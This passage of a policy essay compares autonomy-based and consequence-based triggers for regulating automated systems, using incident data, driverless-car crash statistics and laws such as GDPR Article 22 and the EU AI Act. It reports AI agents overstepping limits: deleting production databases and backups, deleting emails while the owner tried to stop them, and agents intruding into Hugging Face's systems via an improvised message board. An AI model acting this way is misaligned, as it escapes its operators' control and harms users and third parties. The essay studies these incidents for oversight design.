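Allmendinger and colleagues also labelled each incident with one of the OECD's levels of action autonomy, but they do not compare incidents by level in their main results. The levels would be of limited use here because they measure human review rather than discretion.

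#### How well do the counts track reality?

California requires every company that tests driverless cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days, which allows a direct check on incident databases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database gained at most four incidents a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for delays in press coverage did not raise it much. Journalists follow driverless cars closely, so the databases may be an even poorer record of incidents involving systems that attract less attention.

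Even complete incident counts would depend on how often people report harm, how widely they use a system and how often each use goes wrong. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these factors for Americans who turn to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Total conversations on these subjects rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots.

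### Agent incidents at low and high autonomy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, made the most direct attempt to compare incidents by autonomy. They searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for failures in the interaction between people and AI agents, and kept 695 incidents. In 453 of these, which they call low autonomy, the user took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead, and the user only delegated the task, approved its proposals or watched.

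They sorted the failures into 12 types, and an incident could belong to several:

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| User doesn't know it is an AI, or what role it has | 63 | 25 |
| User can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| User can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| User can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| Agent goes beyond what the user asked | 170 | 91 |
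| Nobody notices an error before it spreads | 114 | 38 |
| People see the failure too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over control fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or repair the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Agent's behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Agent's permissions extend beyond their purpose | 16 | 28 |
| User becomes dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 |

All 12 types appear in both columns. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a type needs only one incident in each column to appear in both, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the types from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents.

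The two groups differ most in how much time people had to intervene. People saw the failure too late to stop it in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the low-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues warn against treating these counts as measures of how common a failure is in practice. Their high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, when agents were more capable, so the difference may partly reflect newer products. They also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 incidents in all.

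A side-by-side comparison of the incidents found that higher autonomy changed who got hurt and whether anyone could repair the damage. A chatbot that makes a false claim about someone can in principle correct it. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then could not restore the member's place. That member had never used the agent and had no way to stop it. In the high-autonomy incidents, several agents also destroyed backups or other means of recovery.

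Some low-autonomy incidents were still severe. In two of the cases that Wang and colleagues describe, a 14-year-old boy and a Belgian man died by suicide after growing emotionally dependent on chatbots. In a third, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died while travelling to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. How much the chatbots contributed to such deaths is disputed, and the paper's examples are not a representative sample. But chatbots can clearly be involved in serious harm without carrying out tasks on their own, because they can influence what people believe.

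A more basic limitation is that every system in the collection had to meet a definition of an AI agent. The low-autonomy group therefore consists largely of chatbots and voice assistants, which have wide discretion over what they say, and includes nothing like Knight's router, which followed fixed rules. The study shows what happens when a user is less involved, but it cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than fixed rules.

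Researchers disagree about which level of autonomy to assign a system. Wang and colleagues count a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot as a high-autonomy incident because the driver had largely stopped supervising. Abraham and colleagues exclude Tesla's incidents when reasoning about driverless cars because a person was supposed to be supervising.

### Severity, and which risks companies disclose

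An incident count gives every entry the same weight. Wang and colleagues' collection includes the case of a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and got a dozen delivered for about $31. The AI Incident Database lists the two 737 MAX crashes as one incident.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of incidents from that database on a scale from 0 to 5 for each of ten types of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses its ratings of 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) scored 1 and only ten scored 5.

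The ratings rank incidents by financial harm but do not measure the losses. If each step up the scale meant ten times the loss, the ten incidents rated 5 would have cost about 86 times as much as all 1,166 incidents rated 1 combined. Comparing total financial harm across levels of autonomy would therefore require knowing which systems caused those ten, but Giudici and colleagues do not break down the ratings by autonomy.

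The scale may also understate the worst cases. In an extract from the tracker, a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew gets a 4 for direct physical harm. This is evidently the 737 MAX crash that killed everyone on board. An incident that harmed warehouse workers the same year scores only two points lower, at 2. It appears to be the case in which a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital.

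The tracker records few slow harms. Giudici and colleagues report that it lists only 24 incidents under socioeconomic and environmental harm, compared with 567 under malicious actors.

Company filings have a similar gap. American law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to filings made before and after them, and checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk. Companies had disclosed the risk by their next filing for 67% of system failures, such as errors, false information and security flaws. They had done so for 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the shared supply of information, and concentrations of power.

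In one of the undisclosed cases, changes to Google's search ranking algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income. A ranking system can do this without any new discretion, and the harm falls mainly on people who are not Google's shareholders. A rule that requires disclosure only of what matters to investors can therefore miss a system with great reach, whatever its level of autonomy.

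The 2% figure partly depends on how closely a disclosure must match the incident. If a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counted as covering damage to the supply of information, the share of social system harms that companies never disclosed would fall from 98% to 58%. The study covers only companies that file with the SEC, which excludes OpenAI and TikTok. It measures what companies disclosed, so it cannot show which systems did the most damage.

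### What AI agents have damaged so far

The case against agents rests on more than theory. Wang and colleagues describe several incidents in which agents destroyed data, interrupted services or sent out private records in 2025 and 2026:

| Year | Agent | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Replit's coding agent | Deleted a company's production database during a freeze on changes |
| 2025 | Google's Antigravity | Deleted a user's entire drive partition, most of it for good |
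| 2025 | Amazon's Kiro | Took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours |
| 2026 | A coding agent in Cursor | Deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, and its backups, in about nine seconds |
| 2026 | An OpenClaw agent | Deleted more than 200 emails while its owner tried to stop it |
| 2026 | A financial firm's agent | Exported 45,000 customer records after a deceptive request |

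Most of these incidents harmed one user or one company. Agents can harm more people when others rely on their work. Lovable, a service that builds websites, put a faulty access check in more than 170 applications, one of which exposed 18,697 user records.

Agents have also entered other organisations' systems. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 incidents published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20, the agent had an effect outside the limits its operator had approved. In the largest, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in May 2026. About 1,200 agents shared a message board they had improvised, and about 700 took part in the intrusion.

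Some of these incidents went unnoticed for a long time. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and the company did not detect this until 11 August, 54 days later. Knight's staff, by contrast, noticed their problem within minutes.

The intrusions are strong evidence that agents can obtain access nobody meant to give them, which is the first step in the argument that their harm has no fixed limit. They are weaker evidence about damage, because only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary deployment and the rest occurred in evaluations, internal tests or training. Bouke's method also required a report from the developer, an evaluator or a government body, so the collection depends heavily on what a few companies chose to publish. It covers only agents built on language models, so it has no fixed-rule systems to compare them with.

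### Driver assistance and driverless cars

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. At Level 4, the car drives itself without needing anyone on board to take over, but only under set conditions, such as on the streets of certain cities. Waymo's taxis work this way, although remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck.

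A Level 2 driver is therefore on the loop. At Level 4, a person is normally out of the loop, and the car has more discretion because it must deal with junctions, roadworks and other drivers by itself. American rules are stricter at the higher level:

| Rule | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval before sale | None | None, if the car meets the ordinary safety standards |
| California permit | None | Required for testing and for carrying the public |
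| Crashes that companies must report to the federal regulator | Serious ones, such as those with a death or an airbag deployment | Serious ones and many minor ones |
| Collision reports to California | None specific to the system | Within ten days during testing |

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required crash reports for both Level 2 systems and more highly automated vehicles. Its first release covered about ten and a half months to May 2022. Companies reported 392 crashes with Level 2 systems in use, in which six people died, and 130 crashes of more highly automated vehicles, in which nobody died and one person was seriously injured.

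In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot, a Level 2 system, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In many crashes, an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the collision. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS similarly relied on pilots to make quick corrections.

#### Why the totals can't be compared directly

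Many more cars have Level 2 systems than driverless ones. In December 2023, Tesla recalled its American cars, about 2 million vehicles, to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. The same autumn, the driverless taxi company Cruise recalled the software in its whole fleet of 950 cars. If each Cruise car had done 1,000 times as much harm as each Tesla, the Teslas would still have done about twice as much harm in total.

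Distance is a better denominator than the number of cars, because a taxi may drive all day. Mengesha and colleagues cite Waymo's announcements that its cars had driven 100 million driverless miles by July 2025 and over 200 million by February 2026. They drove about as far in those seven months as in all the years before. If their crash rate per mile had stayed constant, they would also have had about as many crashes in those months as in all the years before, and news readers might have concluded that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

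Crash rates per mile are misleading if the vehicles use different roads. Drivers mostly use Level 2 systems on motorways, which have no junctions and few pedestrians, while driverless taxis have done most of their driving on city streets. Suppose that human drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four in cities. A Level 2 system that had no effect on safety, and that people used for 90% of its miles on motorways and the rest in cities, would have 1.3 crashes per million miles. A driverless taxi that halved the human rate in cities would have 2.0. The taxi would look about 50% more dangerous, even though only the taxi had improved safety.

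For early 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 7.44 million miles with Autopilot in use, against a national average of one per 702,000 miles. The two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different roads, ages of car and kinds of crash. In a peer-reviewed study, transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and driver age, and Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

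It is also hard to separate a Level 2 system's performance from its driver's. If the system steers towards a barrier and the driver corrects it, there is no crash to report. A poor system with careful drivers may therefore have a lower crash rate than a good system whose drivers have stopped paying attention. At Level 4 there is no driver whose corrections keep the system's mistakes out of the crash data.

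A company that runs driverless taxis also learns about almost every scrape, because it owns the cars and equips them with sensors, whereas a carmaker may never hear about a crash in a car it has sold. NHTSA noted that Tesla mostly received data automatically from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. Other carmakers had even less data. Crash counts at Level 2 are therefore probably too low, especially for less severe crashes.

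#### Crash rates per mile

Comparing each level with human drivers on similar roads avoids some of these problems. A Waymo team led by Kristofer Kusano did this in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), using data from 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than the team estimated for human drivers in the same areas. That estimate is imprecise because such crashes are rare, and the team was assessing its own company's cars. However, the study was peer-reviewed, and companies must report the crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the data.

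There is no equally good evidence of a benefit at Level 2. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported in 2024 that it had found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes, and it regarded such systems as more a convenience than a safety feature. Automatic emergency braking, which makes even fewer decisions, has a much stronger safety record.

Death rates are harder to establish. US road crashes kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average about 2.4 deaths in 200 million miles. Even if a driverless fleet had travelled that far without a death, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per 100 million miles. The evidence that Level 4 cars are safer than human drivers is therefore good for injuries but still weak for deaths.

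Permit rules also complicate the comparison. In October 2023 a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, and Cruise later left the robotaxi business. If regulators remove unsafe driverless fleets but leave Level 2 systems on sale, the remaining fleets will look safer partly because of the regulation. Level 4's good record would then be a reason to keep the stricter rules.

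### Harm per system, total harm and the worst case

The road data are more useful than any incident database for measuring harm per system. They suggest that a system with more discretion and no human driver can do less harm per mile than people do, while a system that leaves the driver in charge has no proven benefit. This is evidence against a general rule that risk rises with autonomy, but it should not be extended to software agents, because Waymo's cars perform one well-defined task on streets the company has mapped and tested for years. Nobody has the equivalent of miles driven for agents or fixed-rule software, so the 242 and 453 incidents in Wang and colleagues' two groups cannot be converted to rates.

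Less autonomous systems seem to have caused more total harm so far. On American roads, Level 2 systems have been involved in more recorded deaths than driverless cars, mainly because people use them much more. Outside transport, Robodebt alone wrongly billed more than 400,000 people, almost nine times the number of customer records that the financial firm's agent exported. This comparison covers a period when simple systems were widespread and agents were new. Agents could come to cause more total harm as more organisations give them access to payments, records and infrastructure, even if each agent becomes safer.

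The record is least reliable for the worst case, but two failures at Amazon allow some comparison. In October 2025, the fixed-rule Enactors caused a disruption that lasted about as long as the Kiro agent's outage two months later but did more damage because it hit far more services. An agent with the same access as the Enactors could have done just as much damage.

Of the automated failures described here, that of MCAS was the deadliest, and no agent incident in these collections killed nearly as many people. But if agents had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be an 81% chance of two years passing without one, so their short record offers little reassurance.

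Discretion also does not protect a group of systems from failing together. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at unlit traffic lights, and the company suspended its service.

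## What triggers oversight in existing rules

American regulators treat driverless cars more strictly than cars with a driver. Outside transport, most autonomy-based rules apply either when nobody properly reviews a system's output or when the software does more than follow rules people wrote. Consequence-based rules apply because of what a system could damage or how many people it reaches, no matter who or what makes the decision.

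### When nobody reviews the output

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) interprets the GDPR as clearly favouring keeping a human in the loop.

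The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee sign every refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument after a lender refused a woman a loan and she asked how SCHUFA had scored her. It described its method in broad terms, kept the weights secret and said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not because it did not know how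 SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling moved the trigger from whether a person takes part to how much the output influences the result, which is closer to efficacy. But the court did not say how much influence counts as strong, and frequent agreement between a person's decisions and the output doesn't prove strong influence. If a score and a loan officer each judge 97% of applicants correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree about 94% of the time even if the officer never sees the score. A regulator would need to know what officers do when the score is wrong.

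Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the ruling that a company can appoint a trained overseer, as the EU's AI Act requires for some systems, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the change would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. Member states dropped the change in an early compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The wider package was moving to the European Parliament in June 2026 (Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026).

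#### The UK and California

The UK has kept this kind of trigger but relaxed the restrictions that follow from it. Its amended version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a move from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

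Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if it is "meaningful". Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that the person must review the decision and have the discretion to alter it, not merely rubber-stamp it. Under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, reviewers should also have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and designing a system does not by itself count as involvement in its decisions (Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). The point about design matters for systems that apply fixed rules, because people always choose those rules. Without it, the officials who wrote Robodebt's formula could count as involved in every debt.

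It is less clear whether organisations can apply the test reliably. ICO (2026) cites evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) warns that laws relying on human involvement may be inadequate if that involvement fails to protect people. It cites research in which people accepted a model's advice more readily when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was right. A company that gives its reviewers explanations could therefore make them agree with the model more often without improving their decisions.

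California narrowed its rule while drafting it. A March 2024 draft (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024) covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or substantially facilitates it. The final version covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, according to the test quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

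In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency describes use without any human involvement as higher-risk and says a narrower rule is simpler for businesses. It also removed insurance and criminal justice decisions from the rule's coverage and excluded advertising. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027.

The California rule does not depend on discretion. The California Privacy Protection Agency told a commenter that the rule covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace a human decision, whether or not that technology is AI. It covers a ten-line script that rejects tenants without review, but not an advanced chatbot if a trained letting agent analyses its recommendations, even if the agent nearly always accepts them.

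#### Software that advises doctors

American medical law has a similar exemption. Since 2016, software that gives recommendations to a health professional has not counted as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for them and isn't meant to rely primarily on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. Exempt software needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), no matter how many hospitals use it.

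A tool that only advises can spread very widely. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, although the FDA had not reviewed it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on University of Michigan hospital patients. It missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Doctors could ignore a false alert, but they had no alert to review when the model missed a case.

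FDA guidance from 2022 treats software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption, because a doctor may have no time to check the reasoning. The agency loosened other parts of the guidance in January 2026. Congress also allowed the FDA to regulate exempt software if the agency finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

### When the software follows fixed rules

The AI Act applies only to "AI systems", which it defines as systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. The autonomy condition excludes very little, because the Act's introductory notes describe autonomy as some independence from human involvement, which a thermostat has. The requirement to infer narrows the definition much more, since the notes exclude systems that only carry out operations under rules defined by people.

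The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 name four kinds of software that normally fall outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system: tools that aid mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics, and simple predictions, such as those based on an average. Robodebt's income averaging would almost certainly have fallen outside the definition, regardless of how many people it billed, and so would Knight's router and the protective relays on Spain's power plants.

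Among systems that meet the EU AI Act's definition of AI, the "high-risk" category depends mainly on what a system is for, and includes credit scoring and safety components in electricity supply. A learned model that manages part of a power grid can therefore face strict duties under the Act, while a fixed-rule controller with the same job and the same control over the grid faces none because it falls outside the definition. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

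Human involvement also matters under an exception that lets a provider decide that a listed system is not high-risk because, for example, it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers make this judgement without a regulator checking it first, and that a tool meant to support a decision can still sway it. The exception excludes systems that profile individuals, so it would not cover most credit scores.

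The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The law amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*.

#### Does EU trading law exclude order routers?

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. The definition explicitly excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues.

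The exclusion, however, covers only routers that choose the venue and nothing else. A router that also splits orders and decides when to send the pieces, as Knight's did, is determining quantity and timing, so it counts as algorithmic trading. A firm that used Knight's router in the EU today would have to test it, set limits on its orders and be able to cancel all of them at once.

A faulty exempt router could still send the same order thousands of times. MiFID II partly addresses this by requiring exchanges to be able to reject orders that exceed preset limits or are clearly mistaken.

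### When a failure could do great harm

The American market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether a person or a program generates their orders. Such access is a crude measure of possible harm, but it is easy to establish. These brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, review their controls regularly and have their chief executive certify each year that they comply.

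Knight was subject to the rule and breached it in many ways. The SEC found that in its review, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, without considering how the router might malfunction. In the certificate for 2012, the chief executive did not certify that the controls complied with the rule.

The EU's Digital Services Act uses a social network's reach to trigger oversight, regardless of how autonomous its recommender systems are. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess every year how its design, including its recommender systems, could harm elections, public health or children. It must also reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, offer a feed that does not use profiling and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

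A rule can cover a system without providing a useful remedy. The experiments on chronological feeds give little reason to expect that a feed without profiling would quickly make its users less polarized. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, over verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern X's recommender system, which the Commission was also investigating.

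North American grid companies must rate the computers that control the grid as high, medium or low impact, and the rating determines how strictly they must protect those computers from attack. The rules cover a computer if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An automatic scheme that can cut off at least 300 megawatts of customer demand without an operator starting it is generally rated medium impact. The relays in such a scheme have almost no discretion, yet they get more protection than the computers of a small power plant. However, the ratings concern security and don't show whether the relays have sensible settings.

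Aviation's hazard classes also depend on how bad a failure could be, and Boeing underestimated this for MCAS. In Spain, the problem was in the grid regulations themselves, which required most wind and solar plants to operate at the fixed power factor that contributed to the 2025 blackout. Plants that kept to this setting were complying, so the regulations had to change.

Some newer laws address failures that affect many firms at once. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial regulators can designate a technology supplier as critical if its failure would disrupt many financial firms and those firms could not easily replace it. The regulators designated AWS in November 2025, a month after its outage. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) expect the UK to designate major AI providers under a similar regime by the end of 2026.

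#### The most advanced AI models

Laws on frontier models use several triggers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and the Commission can also consider the number of users. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to the harm that simple systems can do, because a system such as an order router needs almost none.

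SB 53 defines a catastrophe mainly by its size, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few causes, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading its developer's control, and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Autonomy therefore affects which dangers a developer must consider, but not whether the law covers the developer.

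Companies' own safety frameworks mostly use capabilities as the trigger for oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and lists long-range autonomy as an area for further research. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, a mediated effect that needs little autonomy. But these frameworks concern frontier models, so they would not normally cover a conventional feed ranker, even one owned by the same company.

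### Five failures and the rules that covered them

The table compares five of the failures described earlier with these triggers. The two middle columns show whether an autonomy-based rule would have covered the system if it had been in force there at the time. The last column shows which consequence-based rule actually applied.

| Case | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act definition | Consequence-based rule |
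|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Out of scope: no decision about a person | Out of scope: fixed rules | Market access rule: in scope and breached |
| MCAS, 2018–19 | Out of scope: no decision about a person | Out of scope: fixed rules | Aviation hazard classes: in scope, severity misjudged |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | In scope | Out of scope: simple arithmetic | None |
| X's feed ranker, 2023 | Probably out of scope: effects on each person too small | In scope, but not listed as high-risk | Digital Services Act: in scope in the EU from August; no American equivalent |
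| Ohio grid alarm, 2003 | Out of scope: no decision about a person | Out of scope: fixed rules | None enforceable: reliability standards were voluntary |

Article 22 would have covered Robodebt because the scheme issued debts by default, without an official's approval. The government would then have needed a law that authorised the decisions and included safeguards, and it had no such law. The AI Act's definition covers X's ranker because the ranker learns from data to predict what users will do. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to list the recommender systems of the largest social networks as high-risk, but the final Act left them out.

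Autonomy-based rules would therefore have missed three of the five systems. Because these are famous failures, they cannot show what share of all harm such rules miss. A system that falls outside an autonomy-based rule can still be covered by other law. Knight already had to limit its orders, and Boeing already had to assess MCAS. Changing what triggers oversight would not have corrected Knight's failure to comply or Boeing's poor estimate of how pilots would respond.

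In the Ohio case, by contrast, no enforceable rule of either kind applied. Congress responded in 2005 by providing for mandatory reliability standards, with penalties for breaking them.

Criticism of autonomy-based oversight is most convincing where a rule stops applying once a person is involved and no other rule takes over. Before the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency could determine who got a loan, but neither the agency nor the lender had to explain the score. California's narrower rule may leave a similar gap for software that recommends which tenants to accept, though landlords must still obey laws against discrimination.

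Such laws concern the result and usually apply however an organisation reached it. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that it had not discriminated unlawfully because no person had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch privacy regulator rejected this defence. Robodebt, too, was unlawful under ordinary social security law. But people usually invoke such laws after the harm has occurred, and ending Robodebt took more than four years.

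Reed and colleagues, by contrast, worry about agents that choose their own methods. Regulators usually assume that a firm can foresee and control the risks of its activities, and such agents make both harder. The agents may also be unable to give a reliable account of their reasons afterwards. Reed and colleagues think AI that only informs a person leaves the firm's responsibility unchanged, though they accept that people may approve its suggestions without checking them.

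This is a good reason to place additional duties on agents, but a weak reason to place fewer on fixed-rule systems. Knight could have foreseen that leftover code might run again, but the firm did not look for that risk.

### The costs of changing the trigger

A broader trigger would catch more harmful systems, but also many harmless ones. If the AI Act's high-risk duties applied to all software used for a listed purpose, they could cover a spreadsheet that a school uses to add up exam marks. A broad trigger may also go beyond what the legislature authorised. The California Privacy Protection Agency's draft definition included technology that substantially facilitates human decisions. One commenter argued that this conflicted with the state's privacy statute, because "automated" means "without needing human control".

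Compliance can also be expensive. The National Law Review reports that California's agency expected its revised rules to save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64% of the previous draft's projected cost. That implies a remaining cost of about $1.3 billion. Only part of the saving is due to the narrower definition of automated decisions, because the revision also eased the rules on cybersecurity audits.

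Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, argues that a rule covering technology that replaces human decisions is easier to administer than one covering technology that facilitates them, because nobody has to judge how much the technology helped. New York City's law on hiring software gives this argument some support. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published the required bias audit. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders could not tell which.

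Reach can also be hard to measure. The online fashion shop Zalando challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act. The Act covers sales by outside sellers on Zalando's site but not Zalando's sales of its own stock. Zalando estimated that the part the Act covers had about 30 million users, but the Commission counted all 83 million visitors. An EU court sided with the Commission in 2025 because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen the outside sellers' products. Telegram reported 41 million EU users in early 2024, just under the threshold.

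A threshold applied to each company separately can also miss failures that companies share. Suppose that ten social networks with 10 million users each rent the same ranking system. A fault in it could affect up to 100 million people, although no single network comes near 45 million users.

Firms will try to avoid whichever trigger a regulator chooses, so it matters what they have to change to do so. If the trigger depends on human review, the easiest change may be to add a reviewer who approves everything, and if it depends on severity, a firm can argue that a failure would be mild. A physical threshold may have better effects. American grid rules generally rate a power plant's shared control computers as medium impact if they could affect at least 1,500 megawatts of generation. An owner can avoid that rating by separating the computers so that none can affect that much. This saves the owner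 money and prevents one fault from shutting down the whole plant.

### Using both triggers

Article 22 and the AI Act both consider autonomy and consequences, but their strictest duties apply only to systems that meet both conditions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems could do severe harm, that 200 act without human review, and that the two properties are unrelated. A rule that requires both properties would cover 20 systems and miss 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. A rule that requires either one would cover 280, including all 100 dangerous systems and 180 that could not do severe harm.

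A regulator could avoid much of this trade-off by deciding which systems need oversight based on their consequences, and what kind of oversight they need based on their autonomy. All 100 dangerous systems would then be in scope. Those that act too fast for anyone to review would need automatic limits, while those that advise people would need reviewers with time and independent information. Agents with wide discretion would also need monitoring for unplanned actions and restrictions on what they can access.

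After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about the functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates something essential to controlling the aircraft or changes its flight path or speed. MCAS fits this description. The duty applies regardless of whether the system has discretion or whether the manufacturer classes its failure as major or catastrophic, so an optimistic safety assessment would not exempt such a system from disclosure.

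The same test would miss a program that only informs people, such as FirstEnergy's alarm. Today's grid ratings would probably cover the alarm as part of a control centre, because operators depend on it to keep the grid stable.
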